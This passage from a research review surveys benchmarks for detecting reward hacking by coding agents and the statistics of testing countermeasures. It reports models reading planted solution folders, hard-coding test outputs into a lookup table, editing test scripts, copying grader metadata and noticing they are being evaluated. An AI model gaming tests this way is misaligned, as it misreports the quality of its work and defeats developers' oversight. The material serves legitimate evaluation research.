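*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied the method to 89 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of programming and other technical work at a command line. It gave each task an "admin" folder containing the reference solution and tests, with file watchers to log any access to the folder. Five models attempted every task once under each of five prompts. The 2,225 episodes cost about $2,500, or just over a dollar each. The table shows the number of hacked episodes out of those completed.

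| Model | No warning | Told to avoid a possible vulnerability | Told to avoid a possible information leak | Told not to access solutions or tests | Told not to read "admin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30/87 (34.5%) | 14/88 (15.9%) | 5/87 (5.7%) | 0/89 (0%) | 0/88 (0%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 40/89 (44.9%) | 22/88 (25.0%) | 5/88 (5.7%) | 3/88 (3.4%) | 4/88 (4.5%) |
| Kimi K3 | 20/88 (22.7%) | 10/85 (11.8%) | 2/86 (2.3%) | 0/86 (0%) | 0/88 (0%) |
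| Claude Opus 5 | 27/88 (30.7%) | 15/86 (17.4%) | 2/88 (2.3%) | 1/88 (1.1%) | 0/87 (0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41/86 (47.7%) | 52/87 (59.8%) | 46/88 (52.3%) | 6/86 (7.0%) | 14/86 (16.3%) |

The vaguest warning roughly halved hacking in every model except Gemini. Roth and colleagues consider it the most realistic of the prompts, because a developer usually doesn't know which flaws an environment has. The more specific prompts worked better, but a developer who knew enough to write them could fix the flaw instead.

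Each cell has fewer than 90 episodes, so the effect on any single model is uncertain. The vague warning reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate by 19 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 31 if the episodes are independent. Kimi K3's rate fell by 11 points, but the interval just includes zero. Gemini's 12-point increase could also be due to chance.

The watchers reliably detect access but can't reliably detect what the agent intended. In one episode without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read a test file that contained the full reference solution. It disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without the file, but the episode still counted as a hack. The folder's README describes the files but doesn't forbid reading them. GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents, but it ran the scripts in the folder and reasoned that running them might be allowed.

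### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests in two coding benchmarks so that they contradict the instructions. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, two tests expect different answers to the same question. The prompt tells the agent to follow the written instructions if they disagree with the tests, so any episode that passes all the tests counts as a hack.

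Each version based on SWE-bench, in which agents repair real software projects, has 349 tasks, and each version based on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, has 103. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems.

The method misses failed attempts to hack. Its labels are also debatable when the agent corrects a faulty test, which the prompt forbids but many developers would want.

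Because a pass is known to be a hack, the transcripts are useful for testing model judges. Zhong and colleagues found that judges caught 86% to 89% of the hacks on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks.

They also tested several countermeasures. On the conflicting contest problems, a stricter prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, a similar change reduced it only from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent stop and ask for human help on those tasks reduced GPT-5's rate further, from 54% to 9%, but did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. This option suits tasks that have no honest solution. It might do little on an ordinary long task, where the agent could finish honestly but finds cheating easier.

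### Visible and hidden tests

Another design gives the agent one set of tests to work with and keeps a second set hidden. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used it for 30 large programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. The measure of hacking is the difference between the two pass rates:

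Δ = s_visible − s_hidden.

The hidden tests require nothing that the instructions don't, so a correct program should pass both sets and have a gap of zero.

The design can expose blatant cheating. On one task, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had to write a compiler. Codex used an existing compiler to compute the expected outputs of the visible tests and stored them in a 2,900-line table. The result passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search program managing the run selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

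The largest gaps grew with program size. The 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare, so the larger gaps do not necessarily show that agents cheat more on long tasks. More often, the agent had built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because of this problem, and the researchers did not consider it deliberate hacking.

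A program can pass a smaller share of hidden tests than visible ones even if its developers never saw the visible tests. The researchers tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, using a test suite that had played no part in its development. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs. The gap is therefore a useful measure of how much the visible score overstates the quality of the work, but it is not a hack rate.

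A program that fails every test in both sets has a gap of zero, so a countermeasure that made the agent incompetent would appear to eliminate hacking. Researchers can guard against this by reporting the hidden score along with the gap.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier study by the same team presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, turned the comparison into a yes-or-no label. Agents repeatedly revised code to raise a visible score, and the researchers counted a hack if the visible score improved and a hidden score did not. For 43 tasks involving GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, the visible score was the kernel's speed on its own, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model with it. By this definition, 73.8% of the kernel optimisations were hacks, as were 46.8% of the optimisations on ten algorithm problems.

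These rates probably include a lot of honest work, because a kernel can be faster on its own without speeding up the training run it is part of. The study also found that the share of kernel tasks with visible improvement exceeded the share with hidden improvement by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. Some of that increase could come from cheating that builds up over a long run, and some from ordinary overfitting to the visible score.

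The researchers tried a countermeasure called retrospection, in which the model reviews its own work for signs of hacking. On kernels, the hack rate was 78.5% without retrospection, 59.1% when every improvement in the visible score triggered a review, and 61.5% when each step had a 15% probability of triggering one. But probabilities of 10% and 20% gave rates of 81.6% and 79.9%, slightly higher than without retrospection, so part of the reduction at 15% may be due to chance. On the algorithm problems, reviewing every improvement raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

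*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) applied the same design to 38 pairs of kernels and training workloads. Hacking declined over successive versions of an agent, but the study could not identify which changes to the agent caused this.

### Edited test files

The simplest detector checks whether the agent changed the tests. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) puts 154 contest problems in folders where agents can edit both the test cases and the script that runs them. It evaluates three commercial coding agents and compares this detector with hidden tests, model judges and human review.

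On the 145 problems with clear instructions, the detector found six cases, all involving Google's Gemini CLI. In five, the agent deleted the test script after passing the tests, apparently to tidy up, and the researchers did not count this as reward hacking. In the sixth, the agent edited the script, which they did count, although its solution was correct under the original version. The detector could not find hard-coded answers, because writing answers directly into the solution leaves the test files unchanged. Codex hard-coded answers on 0.7% of the 145 problems and Claude Code on 2.1%.

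Hidden tests were also an imperfect way to detect hacks. Across all 154 problems, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Of these, seven were hacks, three used shortcuts that worked only for some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. A GPT-5 judge did better on the clear problems, with one false alarm and no known misses. Gabor and colleagues caution that hacks in short contest problems are probably easier to recognise than those in larger projects.

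### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives agents tasks in data processing, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing files. Thaman planted no exploits, but the agent can read the folders that contain the grader's scripts and metadata, as in many public benchmarks. A program outside the agent's workspace checks the answers, while fixed rules search the episode's log for signs of hacking, such as reading the grader's metadata or changing a protected file. An episode can therefore be both correct and hacked. In one, o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, but it found a precomputed list in the metadata and copied it.

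The 13 models date from 2024 and 2025. Thaman tested each on standard tasks and on harder versions that had more data and tighter limits but the same opportunities to hack.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
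| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The 95% interval for the highest standard rate is 10.0% to 18.5%, and an observed rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged episodes by hand. Three of the flags were wrong, and none of the unflagged episodes contained a hack. But a sample of 50 can't rule out hacks in almost 6% of unflagged episodes, which would nearly double an estimated hack rate of 6.5%.

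To study longer work, Thaman linked two to seven tasks into chains in which each task needed the results of earlier ones. Hacking was rare in the shortest chains, increased moderately up to length four, jumped at length five, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Chains of length five are also the first to include a task that the agent cannot check for itself, so the jump may have more to do with the kind of task than with the length of the chain.

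The chain results are also based on little data. Each model attempted five chains of each length, so the 13 models together attempted 65 per length. The average hack rate at length five was 8.1%, or about five hacked chains. The chains are also not very long. The median honest solution took 12 tool calls on a standard task and 23 on a hard one, so a chain of seven tasks would take roughly 80 to 160 calls, well below the median for HackBench.

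Thaman then made the environment harder to exploit by randomising intermediate outputs, verifying each step, protecting the grader and restricting access to files. Together, these changes reduced the hack rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, a drop of 5.7 percentage points (95% interval 4.8 to 6.6), or 87.7% in relative terms. The success rate barely changed, at 83.2% before and 82.8% after. Individually, the four changes reduced hacking by between 20% and 42%.

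The interval is probably too narrow because its calculation assumes that every evaluation is independent, although the benchmark has only 24 kinds of task. Fixed rules may also miss an exploit that the agent discovers after familiar ones stop working. The models did not change, so the drop is not evidence that they became less inclined to hack.

### What automatic detection gains and loses

The main advantage of a file watcher is that labeling episodes with it costs almost nothing. It also applies the same rule in both arms, whereas a judge's accuracy may differ between them. Planted flaws can raise the base rate of hacking too. Without Gemini, the vague warning reduced hacking on the terminal tasks from 33% to 18%, and detecting that drop takes far fewer episodes than detecting one from 10% to 5%.

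The main disadvantage is that an agent can hack in ways the detector doesn't cover. Roth and colleagues therefore describe their rates as lower bounds. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit in which models told to look for exploits found them in 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* uses a later version with 28 revised tasks, which should have fewer such flaws but probably still has some. If a countermeasure caused agents to switch from the planted exploit to an undetected one, the recorded rate would fall even if they hacked just as often.

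The number of planted flaws also affects the apparent size of a reduction. Suppose an agent exploits each flaw independently with a probability of 10%, and a countermeasure lowers this to 5%. The earlier formula for the episode hack rate then applies, with the number of flaws in place of the number of steps.

| Planted flaws | Without countermeasure | With countermeasure | Reduction in the episode rate |
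|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 38% |
| 30 | 96% | 79% | 18% |

The countermeasure is equally effective in every row, so studies that plant different numbers of flaws should compare the rate per flaw encountered, not the episode rate.

Finally, an agent may notice that a flaw is artificial. It may suspect a trap and behave better than in ordinary work, or it may conclude that the researchers meant it to use the file, as Gemini did in one episode after reading a reference solution. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight automatically scored tests and found that models sometimes mention that they are being evaluated. They made many of the exploits easy so that they could compare weak and strong models, and they acknowledge that this may miss the more complex hacks of the strongest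 models.

### Whether a reduction carries over to natural long tasks

The case for generalising is that planted flaws resemble real ones. Developers do leave solutions and tests where agents can find them, and the *MiMo-V2.6* developers caught agents downloading published fixes without any bait. If a countermeasure makes an agent less willing to use such material, the effect should appear wherever the agent comes across it. Instructions not to cheat have reduced hacking in text games, terminal tasks and impossible coding tasks, which suggests that they act on something more general than one exploit. (The effect can be small, as Prasad and colleagues found with their planted shortcuts.)

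The argument against using these environments is that results vary greatly from one to another. Roth and colleagues also ran four of their models on *ImpossibleBench* and *EVILGENIE*. The models hacked on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks and on at most 2% of the *EVILGENIE* problems. Of the four, GLM-5.2 hacked most often on the terminal tasks and least often on the impossible ones. A countermeasure's effect also varies. A stricter prompt almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on contest problems but reduced it by less than a fifth on larger software tasks. Long natural tasks are probably more like the larger software tasks.

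The timing of hacks is another reason for caution. With the vague warning, half of the first hacks on the terminal tasks came in the first quarter of the episode. In Zheng and colleagues' corpus of mostly unplanted hacks, the median first attempt came after the midpoint. A folder of answers is available from the start, but an agent may discover a natural flaw, or have reason to use one, only after hours of work. A warning that works early in an episode may have less effect that late.

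Suppose an agent copies a leaked answer in 4% of natural long episodes and hacks in some other way in another 6%. If a countermeasure halves the copying and has no effect on the other hacks, a test with planted answers will correctly show a 50% reduction in copying, but the total hack rate in natural episodes will fall by only 20%, from 10% to 8%.

A bad result on a planted test is easier to interpret than a good one. If an agent still opens the answer file in a large share of episodes despite the countermeasure, it will still take an obvious shortcut, and there is little reason to expect it to behave better in environments without planted flaws. A reduction in hacking is more convincing if it holds for several kinds of flaw that the developer did not know about when designing the countermeasure.

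Researchers can also plant flaws in the long tasks they care about. Roth and colleagues provide a script that adds the answer folder and its watchers to any task in the format they use. The long episodes would cost as much to run as before, but nobody would have to read transcripts to detect the planted hacks. People could then read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, as in two-stage labelling.

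## Statistical theory of power: how many episodes it takes to detect a reduction

Even with perfect labels, the number of hacked episodes varies by chance from one set of attempts to the next, so a small study can miss a real reduction. A study's statistical power is the probability that it detects a reduction of a given size if that reduction is real. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.

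### The sample size for two hack rates

Suppose each arm has n independent episodes, and the true episode hack rate is p₁ without the countermeasure and p₂ with it. The difference between the two observed rates has a standard error of

SE = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n).

To be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, the observed one would fall short half the time. To clear the threshold 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

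n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The table shows roughly how many episodes it takes to detect a halving and how much it costs to run both arms. The prices range from about what Roth and colleagues' terminal tasks cost to what a single attempt can cost in Desai and colleagues' benchmark.

| Hack rate | Episodes per arm | Both arms at $1 per episode | At $20 | At $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
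| 50% to 25% | 55 | $110 | $2,200 | $22,000 |
| 20% to 10% | 200 | $400 | $8,000 | $80,000 |
| 10% to 5% | 430 | $860 | $17,200 | $172,000 |
| 5% to 2.5% | 900 | $1,800 | $36,000 | $360,000 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,300 | $4,600 | $92,000 | $920,000 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,700 | $9,400 | $188,000 | $1,880,000 |

When hacks are rare, detecting a halving takes about 47/p₁ episodes per arm, so the study has to run until it has about 47 hacked episodes without the countermeasure and half as many with it. A full reading of one transcript can cost $1,200. At that price, having people label all 860 transcripts in the 10% row would add about a million dollars to the cost of running the episodes.

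The size of the reduction matters just as much. Detecting a cut from 10% to 1% takes about 100 episodes per arm, but detecting a cut from 10% to 8% takes about 3,200.

The running example has 100 episodes per arm and true rates of 10% and 5%. The standard error of the difference is 3.7 percentage points, so the true difference of 5 points is 1.35 standard errors. If detection requires an observed difference of more than 1.96 standard errors, the study has about a 27% chance of detecting this countermeasure, even though it halves reward hacking.

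In a study this small, an observed reduction would have to be at least 7.3 points to be significant, so every significant result would overstate the true reduction.

### Zero and near-zero counts

The formula assumes that the observed rates follow a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when an arm has only a few hacks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested 95% confidence intervals based on this assumption on simulated evaluations. With 100 observations, the intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time.

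Their simulated rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the problem is much worse for rare hacks. If the true rate is 1%, there is a 37% chance of seeing no hacks in 100 episodes. The normal interval then runs from 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate. The table compares this interval with two better ones, all at 95% confidence.

| Hacked episodes in 100 | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Clopper–Pearson interval |
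|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 1 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 5 | 0.7% to 9.3% | 2.2% to 11.2% | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| 10 | 4.1% to 15.9% | 5.5% to 17.4% | 4.9% to 17.6% |

The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is called exact because it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. It is usually wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one.

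There is a quick rule for studies that find no hacks at all. An agent with a hack rate of p gets through n independent episodes without a hack with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so researchers who see no hacks in n episodes can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. This is the rule of three. For 100 episodes, the limit is 3%. (The exact interval in the table reaches 3.6% because it allows for errors in both directions.)

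No hack earned reward in Desai and colleagues' 1,300 episodes, so the rule of three puts the rate of rewarded hacks below 0.23%. But agents shipped a hack in only 132 of those episodes, so the chance that a shipped hack gets past the benchmark's defences could be as high as about 2%. Both limits assume that the episodes are independent, although all 1,300 come from the same 20 tasks.

Fisher's exact test is the usual way to compare two arms with few hacks. It takes the total number of hacked episodes as given and calculates the probability that randomly dividing the episodes between the two arms would split the hacked ones at least as unevenly as observed. For 10 hacks against 5, that probability is 0.28. With 15 hacks in total, the result is significant only if the split is 12 to 3 or more extreme. If the countermeasure arm has no hacks, the other arm needs at least six for a significant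 result, because 5 against 0 gives a probability of 0.06.

Fisher's test is conservative, so it errs towards missing real effects. In the running example, using it lowers the power from about one in four to about one in five. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian comparison that treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the study. For 10 hacks without the countermeasure and 5 with it, this comparison gives a probability of about 90% that the countermeasure lowers the true rate. Many developers would find that useful, though it is well short of the usual standard of proof.

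### Showing a reduction and showing a low rate

A developer about to release an agent may care more about whether hacking is now rare than about whether it fell. A study with 55 episodes per arm can show that a countermeasure halved a hack rate of 50%, but the remaining 25% may still be unacceptable. To show that the rate is below 1%, the developer needs 299 independent episodes without a hack, but no comparison arm. This result would not show that the countermeasure reduced hacking, because the rate may have been below 1% before.

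An agent can easily fail this test even when its true rate is well under the ceiling. At a true rate of 0.5%, it gets through 299 episodes without a hack only 22% of the time, and at 0.1%, 74% of the time. Allowing one hack raises the required number of episodes to 473.

Failing to detect a difference does not show that there is none. If the observed rates in the running example are 10% and 5%, the 95% interval for the change runs from a reduction of 12 percentage points to an increase of 2. To show that a countermeasure has no important effect on, for example, the share of tasks an agent completes, researchers need to decide in advance how large a change in either direction would be unimportant, then show that the whole interval lies within those bounds. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this approach, called equivalence testing, to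 look for changes in a model's behaviour.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

Hack rates vary at three levels: between attempts at the same task, between tasks, and between training runs with the same recipe.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the variation between attempts by running twelve agent set-ups ten times each on 500 software tasks, for a total of 60,000 episodes. For a single set-up, the success rates of the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Turning off the deliberate randomness in the models' output did not remove the variation. They calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement typically takes 9 runs per agent (4,500 episodes), and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 (18,000 episodes).

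They expect long episodes to vary more because small early differences accumulate. But the total variance of a yes-or-no outcome such as hacking depends only on its rate, not on episode length. If chance matters more and the task matters less in long episodes, repeated attempts at a task will resemble each other less, and each attempt will add more information.

Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if attempts at the same task are no more alike than attempts at different tasks, and 1 if they always have the same outcome. With m attempts per task, the design effect (the inflation of the variance) is

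1 + (m − 1)ρ.

In the running example, each arm has 20 tasks and five attempts at each. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so the 100 episodes in an arm give about as much information as 45 independent ones. Running more attempts at the same 20 tasks would help very little, because even an unlimited number would give no more information than 20/0.3, or about 67, independent episodes.

The loss can be large. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) analysed a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was three times as large as it would have been if the questions were independent, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions.

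In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) checked the design effect against real results. For maths problems generated from templates, ρ was about 0.74. The standard deviation of scores was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. For coding tasks from the same software project, ρ was only about 0.04.

The value for hacking could be anywhere in this range. Repeated attempts at one task are probably more alike than attempts at different tasks from one project. METR found that o3 hacked in every attempt at one task but rarely in another suite, which also suggests a high correlation. Researchers can estimate ρ from earlier results before running a study. In Qiu's coding data, results from ten earlier agents predicted how much the choice of tasks would affect a typical new agent's score. The prediction was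 within 3% when the tasks came from two or more projects.

Qiu also found that resampling whole groups of tasks can produce confidence intervals that contain the true score less often than they should. With ten templates, 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time, and with tasks from two software projects, they did so 53% of the time. A study with very few tasks provides too little information about how much tasks differ.

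Ignoring these problems leads to false positives. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If the reported standard error is half its true size, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time will give one 33% of the time.

### The same tasks in both arms

Using the same tasks in both arms, or pairing by task, avoids some of the loss. A task that tempts the agent raises the hack rate in both arms, so it has less effect on the difference between them. Miller gives a formula for the variance of that difference, which in the notation used here is

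Var = [ω² + (σ₁² + σ₂²)/m] / T,

where T is the number of tasks and m is the number of attempts at each task in each arm. The σ² terms measure how much attempts at the same task vary within each arm, and ω² measures how much the countermeasure's effect varies from task to task. Differences in how tempting the tasks are do not appear in the formula unless they also change the effect.

Suppose the agent in the running example hacks in half of its attempts at 4 of the 20 tasks and never at the other 16, which gives an overall rate of 10%. The countermeasure could lower that rate to 5% by halving hacking on all four tasks, or by eliminating it on two and leaving the other two unchanged.

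| Design, with 20 tasks and five attempts at each | Standard error of the difference | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks in each arm, hacking halved on all hackable tasks | 5.8 points | 14% |
| Same tasks, hacking halved on all four | 3.7 points | 27% |
| Same tasks, hacking eliminated on two of the four | 4.3 points | 21% |
| Same tasks, hacking halved on all four, conclusions limited to these 20 tasks | 3.0 points | 39% |

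The first three rows apply to tasks of this kind in general, so they include the uncertainty from which 20 tasks were picked. The last row applies only to these 20 tasks, so ω² drops out. Researchers should state whether their conclusion is about tasks of this kind in general or only the tasks they tested.

More attempts at the same tasks cannot remove the variation in the countermeasure's effect between tasks. With unlimited attempts at these 20 tasks, the standard error would still be 2.2 points if the countermeasure halved hacking on all four hackable tasks, and 3.4 points if it worked on only two. A study with 80% power needs a standard error of 1.8 points. Using more tasks, with fewer attempts at each, reduces the number of episodes needed. With one attempt per arm at each task, 306 episodes per arm would be enough. With five, the study would need 432 episodes per arm if the effect were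 even across the hackable tasks, and about 590 if it were uneven. But building 306 long tasks may well cost more than running the extra episodes.

Pairing individual episodes would help even more, since both arms would get the same random choices and differ only because of the countermeasure, but this doesn't work with agents. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two attempts by the same agent usually diverge within the first 1% of the transcript, even with deliberate randomness turned off.

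### One training run per arm compares two models

If a countermeasure works through training, the training run is the unit of replication, however many episodes each trained model completes. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of countermeasures, trained a small model on programming problems with a loophole, three times for each countermeasure. Most runs ended with either almost no hacking or a hack rate of 40% to 60%. One countermeasure, a penalty based on a monitor that was right 90% of the time, had an average hack rate of 15% because hacking became common in one of its three runs. A developer who had done only one run would probably have reported a rate near zero or near 45%.

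Suppose hacking becomes common in half of all training runs, and a countermeasure has no effect on this. A developer trains one model with the countermeasure and one without. There is a one in four chance that hacking becomes common only in the model without it. The countermeasure will then seem to have eliminated hacking, and testing the two models on more episodes will make the developer more confident in this wrong conclusion.

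Three runs per arm are also too few. Even if hacking takes off in all three runs without the countermeasure and in none of the three with it, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.10. Four runs per arm with the same split give 0.03. If the countermeasure only lowers the chance that hacking takes off from 50% to 25%, the study needs about 55 runs per arm, according to the table of sample sizes with runs counted instead of episodes.

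The benchmark's own significance tests average each problem's results over the three runs and compare the averages across problems. The tests can show that these particular models hack more or less on problems of this kind, but not how a fourth run would turn out, because they don't use the variation between runs.

Smaller differences between runs also matter. If the hack rates of models trained with the same recipe have a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two models has a standard error of at least 4.2 points. Detecting a true difference of 5 points would take six training runs per arm, even if every model's hack rate were measured perfectly. When training is cheap, it is better to train more models and test each on fewer episodes. The benchmark's runs took about three hours on four GPUs. Those that needed an extra GPU cost about $60 each, so eight would cost around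 $500, but almost no one could afford to train a leading model eight times.

A study of a prompt avoids this problem, but its result applies only to the model tested.

### Running more episodes of hack-prone tasks

If hacking is concentrated in certain tasks, researchers can run those tasks more often. Desai and colleagues found that hacking attempts were concentrated in tasks that asked the agent to reconstruct existing software. *AgentLens* (2026) reports a similar pattern for success rates. In five repeats, an agent passed 15 of 32 scenarios every time and failed one every time, so its results varied only on the other 16.

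Suppose a pilot study of 200 tasks finds that an agent hacks in 45% of attempts on 40 tasks and 1.25% of attempts on the other 160, for an overall rate of 10%. A countermeasure halves both rates. Researchers who draw tasks at random would need about 430 episodes per arm to detect the reduction. Devoting 54% of the episodes to the 40 hack-prone tasks, the best split, would lower that to about 180 per arm.

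Researchers must then reweight the results, because the hack-prone tasks are only a fifth of the total. Without weights, the hack rate would appear to be 25% instead of 10%. The other 160 tasks together now have only about 80 episodes per arm, so a single hack among them moves the estimated rate by a percentage point. If the countermeasure shifts hacking from the hack-prone tasks to the others, there will be few episodes in which to detect it. Researchers also need to choose the hack-prone tasks from earlier data. If they use the results of one arm instead, they will pick some tasks that had a high rate by chance, and these will seem to improve in the other arm.

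### Restarting episodes from a saved state

Often an agent has to reach a certain point before it can hack. Researchers can save the state of the episode at that point and run several continuations from it. Statisticians call this splitting, and they use it to estimate the probability of rare events in simulations. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) explains the principle, which is to write a small probability as a product of larger ones:

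P(hack) = P(reaches the state) × P(hack, given the state).

Suppose an agent finds the scorer's files in 20% of episodes, halfway through on average, and exploits them in 5% of those cases, so the hack rate is 1%. In 100 ordinary episodes, the agent finds the files about 20 times and hacks about once. If researchers save the state each time the agent finds the files and continue from each of the 20 saved states nine more times, they observe 200 opportunities to hack instead of 20. The extra continuations use as much compute as 90 full episodes. If the chance of a hack is 5% from every saved state, they reduce the variance of the estimated hack rate by a factor of 7.3. Running 90 more full episodes instead would reduce it by a factor of only 1.9.

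The gain disappears if the saved states differ too much, because repeated continuations from one state are like repeated attempts at one task. If the agent hacks half the time from one state in ten and never from the others, splitting reduces the variance by a factor of 1.8, which is slightly worse than running full episodes.

Restarting an agent partway through an episode is also difficult in practice. *MiRL* (2026), a training method, restarts agents from points where they misbehaved. Saving the computer's full state at every step would take too much storage, so it reruns the agent's recorded commands in a fresh environment and discards any case in which a command returns a different output. A study that did this would lose episodes with unpredictable commands, and those episodes may have a different hack rate from the rest.

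Each arm also needs its own estimate of how often the agent reaches the saved state. If researchers take states from episodes without the countermeasure and continue them with the countermeasure's model, they learn how that model behaves in situations it might never have reached itself. This helps compare how readily the two models exploit an opportunity, but it does not give the hack rate of the countermeasure's model.

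### Stopping early without fooling oneself

Checking the results as they come in and stopping once they are significant can save expensive episodes, but with an ordinary test it raises the chance of a false alarm. Five equally spaced checks, each with a 5% threshold, raise that chance to about 14%.

Sequential tests let researchers check for an effect after every episode. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes one approach, the e-process, in terms of betting. Researchers start with one unit of imaginary money and bet against the hypothesis that there is no effect. If that hypothesis is true, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. Researchers can therefore stop and declare an effect once the money reaches 20 units.

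In a countermeasure study, researchers could run each task once in each arm and look at the pairs in which exactly one of the two episodes contains a hack. If the countermeasure does nothing, the hack is equally likely to be in either arm. A suitable bet starts with 1 unit of money and multiplies it by 4/3 when the hack is in the arm without the countermeasure and by 2/3 when it is in the arm with it. If 10 pairs have the hack in the arm without the countermeasure and 5 have it in the other, the bet ends with 2.3 units, far short of the 20 needed.

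If the true rates are 10% and 5%, this test takes about 340 pairs on average, compared with 430 in a fixed design. The difference is larger when the effect is stronger. If the countermeasure eliminates hacking, the test can stop after 11 hacks in the episodes without it, which takes about 110 pairs. But by chance, a study can run much longer than average. With a budget of 430 pairs, the test has roughly a 75% chance of detecting the halving, slightly lower than with the fixed design.

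The bets are fair only if the countermeasure has no effect on any task. If it helps on some tasks and hurts on others, with an average effect of zero, several pairs from one task can all show a difference in the same direction because of which task was sampled. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) handles a similar problem by betting on independent blocks of observations rather than on the related observations within them. A countermeasure study could bet once per task, after all attempts at that task are finished. The labels also have to be ready before each decision about whether to stop, which is difficult if people take days to read the transcripts.

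### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model estimates the hack rates of all the tasks together. Bowyer and colleagues tested a version in which each task has its own success rate, drawn from a shared distribution. Applied to hacking, it is

θₜ ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)),

where θₜ is the rate on task t, θ is the average rate, and d controls how similar the tasks are. The intraclass correlation is 1/(d + 1). In simulations with small samples and grouped questions, this was the only method they tested whose intervals contained the true value as often as they should.

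The model pulls extreme task rates towards the average. If θ is 10% and d is 2, a task with one hack in five attempts gets an estimated rate of 17% instead of 20%, and a task with none gets 3% instead of 0%. Researchers can add a countermeasure effect that varies from task to task, and another level for training runs, so one analysis covers all three levels of variation.

But with one training run per arm, the data contain no information about how much runs differ, so the model's estimate of that variation depends entirely on what the researchers assumed beforehand. With 20 tasks and 15 hacks, the estimate of how much the countermeasure's effect varies across tasks also depends mostly on their assumptions. Repeating the analysis with different assumptions shows how much they affect the results.

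### Extrapolating from more frequent events

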